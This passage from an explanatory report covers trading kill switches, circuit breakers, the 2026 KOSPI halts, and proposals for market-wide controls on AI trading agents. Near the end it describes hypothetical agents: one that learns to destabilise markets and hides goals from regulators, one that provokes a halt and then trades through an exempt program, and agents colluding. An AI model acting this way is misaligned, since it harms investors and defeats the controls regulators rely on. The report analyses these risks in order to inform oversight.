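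A $30,000 cost can still be well worth paying. The faulty program in the earlier example of an operator's delays loses $2,000 a second, so it loses that much in 15 seconds.

### When several firms stop at once

The firm's accounts leave out the cost to everyone else. In the earlier example, the pension fund sold 600 shares for every cent the price fell, and the price settled 25 cents lower after another investor sold 10,000 shares. Suppose ten market makers of equal size supply all the offers to buy. If some withdraw, each sale moves the price further.

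| Market makers that have stopped | Loop's gain | Total fall in the price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 25 cents |
| One | 0.67 | 33 cents |
| Two | 0.75 | 50 cents |
| Three | 0.86 | $1.00 |
| Four | 1.00 | Continues until the sellers or the rules change |

The first firm to stop adds eight cents to the fall, and the third adds 50. The third firm's risk officer may have the same reasons to stop as the first firm's, and she can't see how many others have already stopped. In a real market, the remaining firms might offer to buy more as the price dropped, which would soften the effect, or they might become cautious and make it worse.

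The triggers for firms' switches affect how likely the firms are to stop together. A trigger based on a firm's own behaviour, such as duplicate orders or an unintended position, usually stops one firm at a time. If many firms instead stop when a share falls by 5%, one fall can remove most of the market's buyers when they are needed. This happened in many individual US shares on the afternoon of 6 May 2010.

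### Whether a kill switch should fire by itself

European rules already require some automatic stops, such as the throttle on repeated executions. The dispute is about whether cancelling all of an algorithm's or a firm's orders should also be automatic or should need a person's approval. ESMA leaves room for both. It says that real-time alerts may lead to predefined actions, from stopping one algorithm in one instrument to using the kill switch, but it does not say that a person has to approve them.

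One argument for human judgment is that a person can recognize false alarms. They can see that a sudden loss comes from a bad price in a data feed, or that a program is halfway through a hedge and needs ten more seconds. They can also call the exchange or stop one strategy instead of twenty. Another argument is that competitors can exploit an automatic trigger. If a competitor guesses that a market maker withdraws after a certain loss, it can try to cause that loss and then trade in the emptier market.

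The strongest evidence on the other side is Knight, where senior people saw the positions at the open but the router went on trading for about 45 minutes. More human judgment might not have helped, because they had too little information and no rule for when to stop. Risk officers also have an incentive to delay, because colleagues can see the business lost when they stop a healthy program, but nobody can prove how large a loss they prevented by stopping a faulty one.

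We can estimate when an automatic stop is worthwhile. Suppose a person would always make the right decision but take longer than the machine. Then the firm should let the switch fire by itself if:

**p × loss per second × seconds saved > (1 − p) × cost of a needless halt**

Here p is the chance that an alarm is genuine. If a faulty program loses $2,000 a second, a person takes 100 seconds to stop it, and a needless halt costs $30,000, the switch should be automatic if more than about 13% of alarms are genuine. The cascade alarm discussed earlier was right only about 5% of the time, so it would not justify an automatic switch in this case. Knight lost about $170,000 a second on average, so the same delay would have cost it $17 million. Even if a needless halt had cost the firm $1 million, one genuine alarm in 18 would have been enough to justify an automatic switch.

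This assumption favours the person, who in reality sometimes decides wrongly even after 100 seconds. But the formula favours the machine by leaving out the harm a needless halt does to other traders.

Automatically halting trading is easiest to justify when the signal almost always means that the firm's own system is malfunctioning. A router that has sent more shares than its customers ordered is broken, so there is no good reason to wait. A 5% fall in the price may have many causes, most of them outside the firm, so a milder automatic response makes more sense, such as reducing order sizes and urgently calling the risk officer.

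Restarting a program is less urgent than stopping it, because losses from new orders don't build up while it is off. The person who restarts it has time to find out what went wrong and whether the positions it left behind still need a hedge.

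## How circuit breakers halt a market and what they cost

A circuit breaker halts all trading in a share, or in the whole market, once the price has moved too far. Someone using a kill switch has to know which firm to stop, but a circuit breaker doesn't require anyone to identify a faulty program or even know whether there is one. But the halt also shuts out buyers, including those who might have stopped the price from falling.

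### A price band around one share

After the Flash Crash, US exchanges adopted price bands for individual shares in a system called limit up–limit down (LULD). The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) describes the current rules. Each share has a reference price, which is the average price of its trades over the previous five minutes. For the shares of most large companies, the band extends 5% above and below it. If the reference price is $50, a fall goes through these steps:

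1. The band runs from $47.50 to $52.50, and exchanges must prevent trades outside it.
2. Selling pushes the lowest offer to sell down to $47.50, and nobody will buy at that price. The share enters a "limit state" of up to 15 seconds.
3. If buyers take the shares on offer or the sellers cancel within that time, trading carries on.
4. If not, trading in the share pauses for five minutes and restarts with an auction.

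In 2025 there were 97,195 limit states. About 11% of them led to a pause, an average of 43 pauses a day. In the rest, somebody bought the shares or withdrew the offer within 15 seconds. Programs probably did most of this, since a person would barely have had time to read an alert and decide.

The band is 10% for smaller companies and wider still for shares that cost $3 or less. For large companies it doubles in the last 25 minutes of the day, so the share in the example could then trade between $45 and $55.

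Because the reference price moves, the bands limit how fast a share can fall but not how far. A share that loses half a percent every minute never gets more than about 2.5% below its reference price, so it could lose a quarter of its value in an hour without reaching the band.

A pause also requires someone to offer shares at the edge of the band. If buyers leave and the highest bid drops to $46 while the lowest offer stays at $49, trading does not pause automatically. This happened more than a million times in 2025. The LULD Plan Operating Committee considers it much less important than a limit state, because it reflects only a wide gap between buyers and sellers, often just after the market opens. An operator might still treat it as a warning that the order book is thin.

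These bands apply only from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. New York time, but five US exchanges plan to start trading 23 hours a day on 6 December 2026, according to Mint's *Nasdaq, NYSE Arca, and more*. In August, the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) approved temporary overnight bands, from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. They are based on the official close and the last sale as of 7:45 p.m., and run from 20% below the lower price to 20% above the higher one. If a share closed at $50 and last sold at $48, it can trade overnight between $38.40 and $60.

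Trading does not pause automatically at night, but exchanges must prevent trades outside the band. The exchange that lists a share can halt it, but someone has to make that decision, and the share then stays halted for the rest of the overnight session. Neither set of bands covers 4 a.m. to 9:30 a.m., when many companies publish their results. The exchanges ended the overnight bands at 4 a.m. so that prices could adjust to such news.

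### Halting the whole market

US market-wide halts depend on how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close. If it closed at 6,000, the thresholds are:

| Fall | Index level | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 5,580 | 15-minute halt, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| 13% | 5,220 | Another 15-minute halt, with the same exception |
| 20% | 4,800 | No more trading that day |

The exchanges and FINRA, with advisers from trading firms and fund managers, described how market-wide halts work in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021). From 9:30 a.m., a central data system receives a new value of the index every second. When the index has dropped 7%, the system alerts the exchanges, which halt trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds. Trading in each share restarts with an auction on the exchange that lists it. The halts at the first two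 thresholds can each occur only once a day.

Exchanges have repeatedly had to change the thresholds. In 1988, after the October 1987 crash, they set the first threshold at a fall of 250 points in the Dow Jones index, then 12% of the index. By October 1997 they had raised it to 350 points, but share prices had risen so much that a fall of only 4.5% halted the market. The exchanges then switched to percentages and raised the first threshold to 10%. In the Flash Crash the Dow fell by about 9%, so the market-wide breaker did not trigger, and the exchanges later lowered the threshold to 7%.

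### Futures pauses and European auctions

Futures exchanges have their own limits. Some trigger a short pause, such as the five-second pause that stopped E-mini trading in 2010. Others let trading continue, but not below a certain price. In October 2020, the CME changed the overnight limit for its main share index futures from 5% to 7% and added a second limit of 3.5% that moves with the market.

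European exchanges usually interrupt trading with an auction. At the time of a study by the UK's financial regulator, the London Stock Exchange stopped a trade in a large company's shares if the price was more than 3% away from the last trade or more than 8% away from the last auction price. If the last auction set a price of £10 and the share last traded at £9.40, a sale at £9.15 would breach only the 8% limit. The exchange would then collect orders for five minutes and execute as many as possible at a single price.

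Suppose an investor wants to sell 12,000 shares at any price. When the order arrives, buyers are bidding for 3,000 shares at £9.70 and 9,000 at £9.00. During the five-minute auction, new buyers bid for 5,000 shares at £9.60 and 6,000 at £9.50. Buyers will now take 14,000 shares at £9.50, so the seller gets that price for all 12,000. Without the auction, three quarters of the order would have sold at £9.00, but the auction helps only because the new buyers arrive before it ends.

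### What people can do during a halt

People can use a trading halt without knowing how anyone's algorithm works. In five minutes, a market maker's staff can check whether a price feed is broken and whether the firm's positions are correct, withdraw old orders, and ask for permission to hold more shares. In fifteen minutes, a pension fund might decide that prices have fallen far enough to buy, and a firm that is short of cash can call its bank.

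The exchanges also need the time to coordinate. On each of the four days in March 2020 when the US market halted, the New York Stock Exchange started a conference call with other exchanges and regulators before the index had fallen 7%. The call stayed open until every share was trading again.

A halt can also weaken a cascade, but only if it brings back buyers. In the earlier example of a growing cascade, each round of selling was 20% larger than the one before. After five rounds, programs had sold 7,442 contracts, the price had dropped 18 points, and the next round would be 2,488 contracts. Suppose trading halts at that point. If market makers return and the loop's gain drops to 0.5, the price falls another five points in total. If they stay away, it falls another 44 points in the next five rounds.

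Even a successful halt can hurt investors and market makers. The US market-wide halts in March 2020 also closed trading in about 900,000 options series, so investors couldn't use them to insure against a further fall. A fund that must pay its investors that afternoon can't raise the money by selling shares during a halt. A market maker with a half-finished hedge stays exposed, as it would after using a kill switch, but it can't complete the hedge by hand because the market is closed.

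### August 2015, when funds halted and their shares did not

On the morning of 24 August 2015, US shares opened sharply lower after a fall in China. SEC staff later counted 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds that day, about 30 times the daily average for 2025. Most of the pauses were in the funds.

A market maker prices an exchange-traded fund by adding up the prices of the shares the fund holds. That morning, many shares opened late or paused, so market makers couldn't tell what some funds were worth or hedge them properly. They bid low or withdrew, and several large funds briefly traded far below the value of the shares they held.

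The pauses then slowed the recovery. Suppose a fund's shares are worth $95, but the fund opens at $70 with an upper limit of $73.50. Buyers willing to pay $90 have to wait for a pause and an auction. If each auction raised the price by only 5%, getting back to $95 would take six pauses, or 30 minutes. Auctions can move prices further than that, but the limits can still prolong the kind of mispricing they are meant to prevent.

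Some exchanges changed how funds reopen after a halt. If the orders in the reopening auction imply a price outside the permitted range, the exchange waits longer and widens the range. The MWCB Working Group reported that in March 2020, funds under this rule were less likely than other funds to pause again within half an hour of a market-wide halt. The rule may not explain all of the difference, because the two groups held different investments and traded on different exchanges. Nasdaq has since adopted the rule.

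### Four halts in March 2020

Before March 2020, the US market-wide circuit breaker had halted trading on only one day, in October 1997. As the coronavirus spread that March, it halted trading on four days in a span of eight trading days.

| Date | Start of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
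| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

These were not fast cascades like the one in 2010. On the first three days, futures had already hit their limits overnight, and the index was down 7% as soon as enough shares had opened. On 16 March this took one second, so most S&P 500 shares had not yet opened on their main exchange. On 18 March the decline took more than two hours. In each case, news reports explained why prices were falling.

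Although the index fell further after every halt, the working group concluded that the halts calmed the market without causing harm. Prices became less volatile after trading restarted, and every S&P 500 share reopened within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. Reopening was quickest on 18 March, perhaps partly because firms had learned from the first three halts. But the market might have calmed without the halts, and the group had no similar day without one for comparison. The group's members were also the exchanges that run the circuit breakers and firms that trade on those exchanges.

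*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* tries to solve the comparison problem by measuring changes around the halts against changes in a comparison group. The study found that prices moved more, and the gap between buying and selling prices widened, immediately after the market reopened. However, trading volume rose, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. These last two effects are roughly what a useful halt should produce, although anyone who had to trade in the first few minutes faced higher trading costs.

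The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, reached a similar conclusion in a study it announced in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*. Investment Executive reports that, in this study too, selling pressure eased after the halts but the gap between buying and selling prices widened. The trade body has an interest in the result, but it would have had no reason to invent the higher trading costs it found.

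### What the London halts show

London has far more halts to study because its circuit breakers apply to single shares. The FCA's *Catching a falling knife* (2017) concluded that they broadly worked as intended. Between January 2014 and June 2015 there were 20,349 halts, most of them in rarely traded shares. Only 397 involved the 350 large companies in the main index. The FCA studied 51 of these, all following sudden price falls during the day. It excluded halts near the opening and closing auctions, and days when news about a company triggered several halts.

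Most of the 51 falls lasted several minutes or longer, and only a few ended within seconds. During the five-minute auction, trading almost stopped on other exchanges too. When normal trading resumed, prices moved sharply for about a minute. The number of shares on offer and the cost of trading then quickly returned to normal.

The FCA also found that high-frequency firms as a group bought while prices fell and kept buying afterwards. Large investment banks sold the most, often because one or more of them were executing a very large order. In the Flash Crash, by contrast, high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts over four minutes as the price fell. The London result is reassuring, but it is an average over 51 mostly slower events. Some of the banks' orders may also have come from high-frequency firms that trade through them.

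The halts may not have caused the quick recovery, since a price pushed down by one large order may recover without a halt once the order is complete. *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange* (Brugler and Linton, 2014) found that a halt may not improve trading in the halted share, but in a falling market it helps prevent poor trading conditions from spreading to other shares. The Keynes Fund's description of the project acknowledges that the data could not isolate the effect on the halted share. The effect on other shares is more important to a regulator worried about a cascade.

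Halts also catch ordinary mistakes. An FCA official quoted by Markets Media said there were 9,700 trading halts in London in 2014, and that careless or incorrect orders caused some of them. A price limit works the same way whether a person typed an extra zero or a neural network misinterpreted market data.

### Whether a halt attracts the price

A trader who expects a trading halt may sell while the market is still open. If enough traders do this, their selling pushes the price down to the threshold, and the circuit breaker worsens the fall it was meant to limit. Economists call this the magnet effect.

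*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) showed how a circuit breaker could do harm even if all investors are rational. Its model has optimistic and pessimistic investors, and the optimists borrow money to buy more shares than they could otherwise afford. This is safe while the market is open, because they can sell some shares and repay part of the loan whenever the price drops.

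Suppose an optimist owns $200 million of shares, half of them bought with borrowed money. If the market closes and the shares lose more than half their value before it reopens, the optimist can't repay the loan. The chance of this may be tiny, but in the model the optimists won't risk ruin, so they sell shares to repay their loans before the market closes. The remaining buyers are the pessimists, who will buy only at a lower price.

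Other investors can work this out in advance, so the price starts to fall before it reaches the threshold. The fall brings the threshold closer, which makes a halt more likely and gives the optimists more reason to sell. The model predicts that:

- a circuit breaker lowers share prices even on days when there is no halt
- prices move more as they approach the threshold
- the market reaches the threshold more often than it would have done without the rule

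In the basic version of the model, a halt closes the market for the rest of the day. A 15-minute halt should have a weaker effect, because much less can happen before the optimists can sell again. Two thresholds close together should be worse than one, since after the first halt everyone knows the second threshold is near.

China's circuit breaker had both faults. From 4 January 2016, a 5% fall in the index of the 300 largest Chinese shares stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On the first day, the index reached the 7% limit about seven minutes after trading resumed from the 5% halt. On 7 January it reached both limits again, and the trading day lasted about half an hour, including the 15-minute halt. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

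According to the MWCB Working Group, a committee advising the SEC took this as some evidence of a magnet effect and in 2016 suggested raising the first US threshold from 7% to 10%. But Chinese shares would probably have fallen even without the breaker. The Shanghai index lost more than 6% on 26 January, when no rule was in force. The breaker may have sped up the falls without being their main cause.

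The October 1997 halts in the United States followed a similar pattern. The first stopped trading from 2:36 to 3:06 p.m. By 3:30 the market had fallen to the second threshold, which closed it for the day. The exchanges later concluded that the thresholds may have added to the selling because they were so close together and the second ended the day's trading.

The evidence from March 2020 points against a magnet effect. The World Federation of Exchanges' study found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before a halt, according to Global Trading. On 11 March the S&P 500 fell by as much as 6.07%, then turned back before reaching the 7% threshold. The working group also argued that the index kept falling after each halt and settled at levels unrelated to the 7% and 13% thresholds. This argument is weaker because the magnet effect concerns what traders do before a halt.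 An index that keeps falling afterwards could still have reached the threshold sooner than it should have.

On the whole, the evidence suggests that a circuit breaker's design matters more than whether there is one. In the two clearest suspected cases, the second threshold was close to the first and closed the market for the day. US thresholds are now at least six percentage points apart, and only the last one closes the market for the day. Nobody knows what traders would do if the S&P 500 had fallen 18% and the market was about to close, because this has never happened under the current rules.

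### Korea's halts in 2026

South Korea's main share index, the KOSPI, had six market-wide halts before 2026. It had ten more in 2026 by 6 November, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026), though some other news outlets count eleven. The memory chip makers Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix account for more than half of the index, so any doubt about spending on AI affects the whole market.

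Korea has two safeguards. The first, called a sidecar, stops program trading for five minutes if futures on the country's 200 main shares rise or fall by 5% for at least a minute (Kim, 2025, *Sidecar triggered on Kospi as index drops by more than 5%*). It is unusual because it stops program trades linked to index futures while people go on trading ordinary shares. The second halts all trading for 20 minutes if the KOSPI index falls by 8% for a minute. Traders can cancel orders during the halt but can't enter new ones until the ten-minute auction that follows (UA.News, 2026, *Trading halted in South Korea after KOSPI fell more than 8%*, citing The Rio Times).

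UA.News' *South Korea’s Kospi falls 8%; trading halts triggered on Kospi and Kosdaq*, citing the Korea Herald, reports that the index opened 5.6% lower on 15 October. The exchange suspended program selling at 9:07, but the index did not trigger the full halt until 12:38, more than three and a half hours after the market opened. People had plenty of time to see what was happening and decide what to do.

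On 6 November the full halt came at 9:03, about two minutes after the index opened 2.2% lower. The fall was probably a reaction to overnight news rather than a fast cascade. Technology shares had fallen in New York overnight because investors feared that the result of the US midterm elections would slow construction of AI data centres. An index also uses old prices for shares that have not yet opened, so part of the fall may have come from those prices being updated to reflect the overnight news. According to IBTimes Australia's *KOSPI Plunges 6% After Triggering Circuit Breaker*, foreign funds led the selling.

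On both days, the sellers seem to have acted deliberately on news. Many of the funds probably used execution algorithms, as professional investors usually do. The news reports contain no evidence that programs triggered one another's selling, but only the exchange's order records could rule that out.

Three earlier halts that year help put these two in context. The times and figures come from The Korea Herald's *Kospi, Kosdaq tumble for 2nd day on Iran war jitters*, The Korea Times' *KOSPI slides nearly 6% amid profit-taking in chips* (2026) and IBTimes Australia's *South Korea's KOSPI Plunges 10.84% in Historic Crash*.

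| Date | Program selling stopped | Whole market halted | Fall later that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | 9:06 | 11:19 | 9.7% at 2 p.m., after a low of 12.7% |
| 26 June | 11:12 | 12:10 | 5.8% at the close |
| 28 July | 9:06 | Later in the morning | 10.8% at the close |
| 15 October | 9:07 | 12:38 | 7.6% at the close |
| 6 November | No report of this before the halt | 9:03 | 6.0% at the close |

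After three of the five halts, the index closed above the level that had triggered the halt. In July it closed well below that level, and in March it fell much further before recovering a little. The halts gave people time to think, and some decided to sell.

Stopping the programs for five minutes did not prevent a full halt on four of these days. The table leaves out days when the sidecar was enough or the fall would have ended anyway, so this is only weak evidence that programs were not the main problem. The exchange stopped program trading in consecutive sessions on 20 and 23 November. On 23 November the index fell by as much as 5.8% and then recovered part of the loss, according to IBTimes Australia's *Kospi Tumbles Over 3% as AI Sell-Off Triggers Sidecar Halt* (2026).

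### Trading that continues elsewhere

A halt on one exchange does not stop anyone from trading the same asset, or a similar one, on another. In March 2020 the CME did not receive the automatic signal that halted US shares. Its staff waited for an announcement on a conference call and then stopped futures trading by hand, about a minute late in each of the four halts. Traders exchanged roughly 4,400 contracts in those four minutes. Options exchanges also recorded about 5,000 trades after the halts had begun. They cancelled these trades, but the CME let its own stand. A firm that bought an option and hedged it with futures during one of those minutes could have had its option trade cancelled and still held the futures.

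Share index futures now restart five minutes before shares do, so that share traders have a recent price to go by. Optiver's *Market-wide circuit breakers* argues for similar coordination outside regular hours. Optiver is a trading firm that would benefit from hedging at those times, but price differences between the two markets are also one way a fall spreads.

European law lets traders use other exchanges while the London Stock Exchange holds its auction, but trading on those exchanges mostly stopped. The FCA suggests that traders saw little sense in using a smaller market before the auction had set a price. Dark pools, which hide orders and take their prices from the main exchange, could not operate.

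Investors in Korean shares may have more reason to trade elsewhere. Funds that trade in the United States and own Korean shares can stay open while Seoul is halted. The October halt began at 11:38 p.m. the previous day in New York, a time that the new overnight session will cover from December. A fund that started the night at $50 could then drop to $40 before reaching its price band, even though nobody could trade the shares it owned. There would be no automatic pause. Traders in Seoul would see that price before their market reopened.

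Crypto exchanges have no common circuit breaker. On 10 October 2025, prices fell sharply after President Trump threatened a further 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Many traders had borrowed heavily. Someone who puts up $1,000 to hold $10,000 of bitcoin loses the whole $1,000 if the price falls by 10%, so an exchange's program closes the position shortly before that. The sale lowers the price further, which can trigger more forced closures. The data company CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of them within 24 hours and said the true total was probably higher, because the largest exchange, Binance, reported at most one closure per second.

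A person's decision started the fall, but the selling that followed was largely automatic. Each exchange applied its own rules and prices. A token meant to be worth one dollar fell to about 65 cents on Binance but stayed close to a dollar elsewhere. Binance used its own price to value the tokens customers had put up as security, so it closed positions that another exchange would have left open. It later paid customers about $283 million in compensation.

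Several exchanges also had too few buyers for the positions they were closing, so they forcibly closed the profitable trades of customers who had bet on a fall. A market maker that had made such a bet to hedge bitcoin it owned on another exchange lost the hedge and was left holding bitcoin in a falling market.

If only one exchange had paused trading that evening, traders could have sold on the others. When that exchange reopened, its program would have checked customers' collateral against the new, lower price and closed many of their positions at once. A pause would have worked only if most of the large exchanges had stopped together, and no operator had the authority to order that.

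## Market-wide controls for AI agents and proposals to slow trading

As with the crypto exchanges, no one can yet stop every AI trading agent at once. Central bankers have begun to ask whether someone should have that power. An older proposal would slow trading so that speed matters less for all programs, with or without AI.

### How far agents trade on their own

The most useful figures come from a survey that the Bank of England ran with the FCA, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). The 196 respondents included banks, insurers and investment firms, and 105 of them completed the full version, which asked about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that among those 105:

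- 80% had deployed AI agents, and another 14% planned to within a year
- 46% had agents that could carry out actions within set rules
- 22% had agents that needed a person's approval for certain actions
- 2% had agents with broad autonomy, which start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time
- at most 9% expected to use agents to execute trades, even counting plans for the coming year

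The 2% is about two firms. It probably understates how many firms let agents act without approval, because an agent that follows set rules may not request approval each time either. Many of those actions have nothing to do with markets, since firms mostly use agents for office productivity and coding. The last figure, which is nine firms at most, matters more for a market cascade.

Other surveys cover different firms and define autonomy differently. Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large institutions in July and August 2026 and found that 30% used agents, partly for trading-related work, and another 25% were testing them, according to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查*. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, reported in June that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. The difference from the British 2% almost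 certainly comes from how autonomy is defined, since an agent can have some autonomy, such as filing documents unasked, without being able to crash a market.

Large trading firms appear cautious. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions on its own, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report.

None of these surveys measures what share of trading comes from agents. They also leave out retail customers who trade through a broker's AI agents.

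### What officials fear

In her June 2026 speech, Breeden said that keeping a human in the loop for all agent actions is "unlikely to be realistic," because agents work at a scale and speed that existing rules were not designed for. She therefore wants to know whether the financial system as a whole can observe and contain agents' behaviour, as well as whether each firm uses its models properly. She raised the possibility of guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty models caused a meltdown.

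Breeden mentioned the guardrails as something that simulation work, including Project Logos, could explore, so Computer Weekly's headline, *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*, makes the idea sound more advanced than it is. She also suggested building public policy objectives into the agents' goals. Members of Parliament had criticised the Bank and the FCA in January for a "wait-and-see approach" to AI, so she had reason to show that the Bank was considering its options.

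In his 2024 speech, Hall described in more detail what could go wrong. He imagined two trading agents built on neural networks. The first, "Val," buys assets priced below their fundamental value and sells those priced above it. If Val outperforms people, investors move their money to Val and similar agents, and the market loses the variety of opinion that helps it absorb shocks. Hall compared this with the hedge fund LTCM, which nearly collapsed in 1998 after other firms had hired mathematicians to pursue the same kind of trades.

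The second agent, "Flo," predicts what other traders will do. It might learn that it earns most when markets are unstable, and then act to make a shock worse. Its behaviour on a normal day would not reveal this. Hall suggested training such agents on the regulators' rule book and testing whether they value compliance itself or only avoid getting caught. He also wanted regular stress tests for hidden goals, because an agent can change as it learns. He was describing a possible future and saw nothing like it in the 2024 market.

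By November 2026 he was still warning that agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*), but he did not call for new regulation. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), he argued that finance has always delegated decisions to people whose interests differ from their employers', and he emphasised governance, transparency and accountability under existing rules. That approach works well for deciding who is responsible, but is less useful in a cascade where all the agents sell at once while complying with the rules.

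Tobias Adrian of the International Monetary Fund worries more about markets that lack the usual safeguards. In *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability* (Adrian, 2026), he points out that AI speeds up the writing and testing of trading strategies, so fast automated trading may spread from shares to less liquid assets. Many of those trade over the counter, directly between dealers and clients. With no central exchange, there may be nobody to impose a circuit breaker. He also thinks regulators may struggle to monitor agents' interactions in real time.

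Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned in a speech in Milan on 16 November of herd-like trading and of self-learning algorithms that could manipulate or destabilise markets, according to CNA. In a Fed survey, 87% of contacts named AI as a salient risk, but their concerns also included cyberattacks and a fall in AI companies' shares, so the figure does not measure concern about trading agents.

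Ten days later, the summary of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control agents, both individually and in groups. It linked this difficulty mainly to cyber and operational risks. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank's committee also examined what happens when agents at several firms respond to similar information. These officials broadly agree on the danger, but none of the speeches explains how a market-wide switch would work.

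### Which orders come from an agent

A switch to stop AI agents from trading requires a way to distinguish their orders from everyone else's. European rules already require traders to mark orders that come from algorithms and to identify the algorithm responsible. But the identifier is only a code, so the exchange can't tell from it whether a language model or a simple rule chose the trade.

A better label would need a definition of an agent. If the definition covers only models that send orders themselves, a firm can avoid it by having the model pass its decisions to a simple program that sends the orders. If it covers every order a model has influenced, it includes orders from a fund that uses a neural network to forecast volume, and the switch would stop a large part of ordinary trading.

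Legal 500 reports that the FCA plans to work with the industry and AI developers on a framework for the identity and delegated authority of agents that act on a customer's behalf. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, lists stronger options, including compulsory registration, limits on volume, and powers prepared in advance to cut agents off. The post concerns digital wallets that agents control. A wallet provider can check who is opening a wallet, while an exchange receives only an order from a broker.

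### Seeing correlation before prices move

Suppose 1,000 agents each buy or sell 100 shares, with equal probability. If they decide independently, their purchases and sales nearly cancel out, and the typical imbalance is about 3,200 shares. If the correlation between any two agents is 0.1, the typical imbalance is about 31,800 shares, ten times as large. A regulator who could add up the trades of all 1,000 agents would soon see such a weak correlation, while somebody who watched only two of them would need hundreds of trades to notice it.

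That requires labelled orders from every venue in real time, and exchanges have such data only for their own order books. The FCA is building an AI agent, a "market first responder," to help it supervise about 9,000 smaller firms that report their trades. According to the National Law Review's *Agentic AI* (2026), the FCA's chief executive says the agent will draw on data sets that run to a billion rows a day. It is meant to tackle market abuse faster rather than to measure how alike agents are.

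Even perfect trading data might give no warning, because agents can act independently for months and then all sell the first time they receive a particular piece of news. By the time the data shows the excess of sell orders, it is already moving the price. Data on positions could help earlier by showing whether many agents hold the same shares and so might all need to sell them. Another option is to test copies of the agents on the same invented news and count how many would sell, though firms would have to hand over their models and prompts.

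One crude indicator is that the three largest suppliers of access to AI models accounted for 54% of the relationships firms reported in the 2026 survey, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). However, experiments have found that models from different companies can make similar mistakes, so a wider choice of suppliers may not help much.

### Who would decide

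The US securities regulator can suspend trading in a share for up to ten business days, and in an emergency it can suspend all share trading. These suspensions apply to all traders, whether human or AI. No regulator appears to have a ready-made way to stop only the AI agents in a market.

The FCA told Parliament in October that it was not asking for new powers over AI. The Bank Underground post suggests that a central bank might hold emergency controls where financial stability is at risk. But an agent in London can trade in New York using a model that runs in a third country, so several authorities would have to agree to use the controls, which they could not do during a fast cascade. The controls would therefore need an automatic trigger, and the authorities would mainly have to decide where to set it.

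They could instead order the model suppliers to stop serving trading firms. This avoids the labelling problem, but it could also interrupt customer service and fraud checks that use the same models. An agent that loses its model also leaves its open orders in the book, at prices that nobody is updating.

### What stopping the agents would do to the price

Whether a switch would calm a cascade depends on what the agents are doing when it takes effect. If they account for a share *s* of the selling that a falling price triggers, and a share *b* of the standing offers to buy, then stopping them changes the loop's gain as follows:

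**new gain = old gain × (1 − s) / (1 − b)**

A cascade grows when the gain is above one. The figures below start from a gain of 1.2 and assume that everyone else behaves as before.

| Agents' share of triggered selling | Agents' share of offers to buy | Gain after the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 0.75 |
| 30% | 30% | 1.20 |
| 20% | 50% | 1.92 |

The switch stops the cascade in the first case and makes it much worse in the third. An operator would have to know both shares at that moment, and the shares can change within seconds as market makers withdraw. A circuit breaker avoids this problem because it stops everyone from trading.

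Stopping AI agents across a whole market would leave their owners with half-finished hedges, as a firm's own kill switch would. Letting agents reduce their positions but not open new ones could backfire at that scale, because agents that own shares reduce their positions by selling them.

### What firms would do in advance

A firm that expects the switch can sell earlier, as traders may do when they see a circuit breaker coming. It can also route its decisions through a program that doesn't count as an agent, or trade somewhere the switch doesn't reach. A market maker might decide not to use agents for standing offers, which would be a drawback in quiet markets but might make the market more resilient.

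An agent like Hall's Flo could also learn to profit from the switch without anyone deliberately programming it to. If stopping the other agents empties the order book, whoever can still trade can buy very cheaply, so the agent could profit by provoking a halt and then trading through an exempt program.

| Part of a market-wide switch | What exists | What is only a proposal or missing |
|---|---|---|
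| Identifying agents | Codes for algorithms in Europe | A label for AI agents, or a register of them |
| Detecting correlation | Each exchange's own order data, later trade reports | A live view across venues, joint tests of firms' agents |
| Deciding | Powers to suspend trading in a share or market | Authority to stop one type of trader, and an agreement between countries |
| Stopping | Firms' and exchanges' kill switches, circuit breakers | A signal that reaches every agent at once |
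| Open positions | Each firm's own procedure | Any common rule |

The third row is the hardest to fill because the switch may have to act before anyone knows whether AI agents caused the fall. A rule that applies to every order above a certain size or speed would not need a definition of AI. Hong Kong's regulator similarly wants controls inside firms to match what an application may do and the harm it could cause, and it does not require a person to approve every action.

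### Trading in batches

Another approach is to change how exchanges handle orders instead of restricting the agents. Most exchanges process orders one at a time, which is why programs race to be first. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), the economists Budish, Cramton and Shim propose frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then executes as many as possible at a single price.

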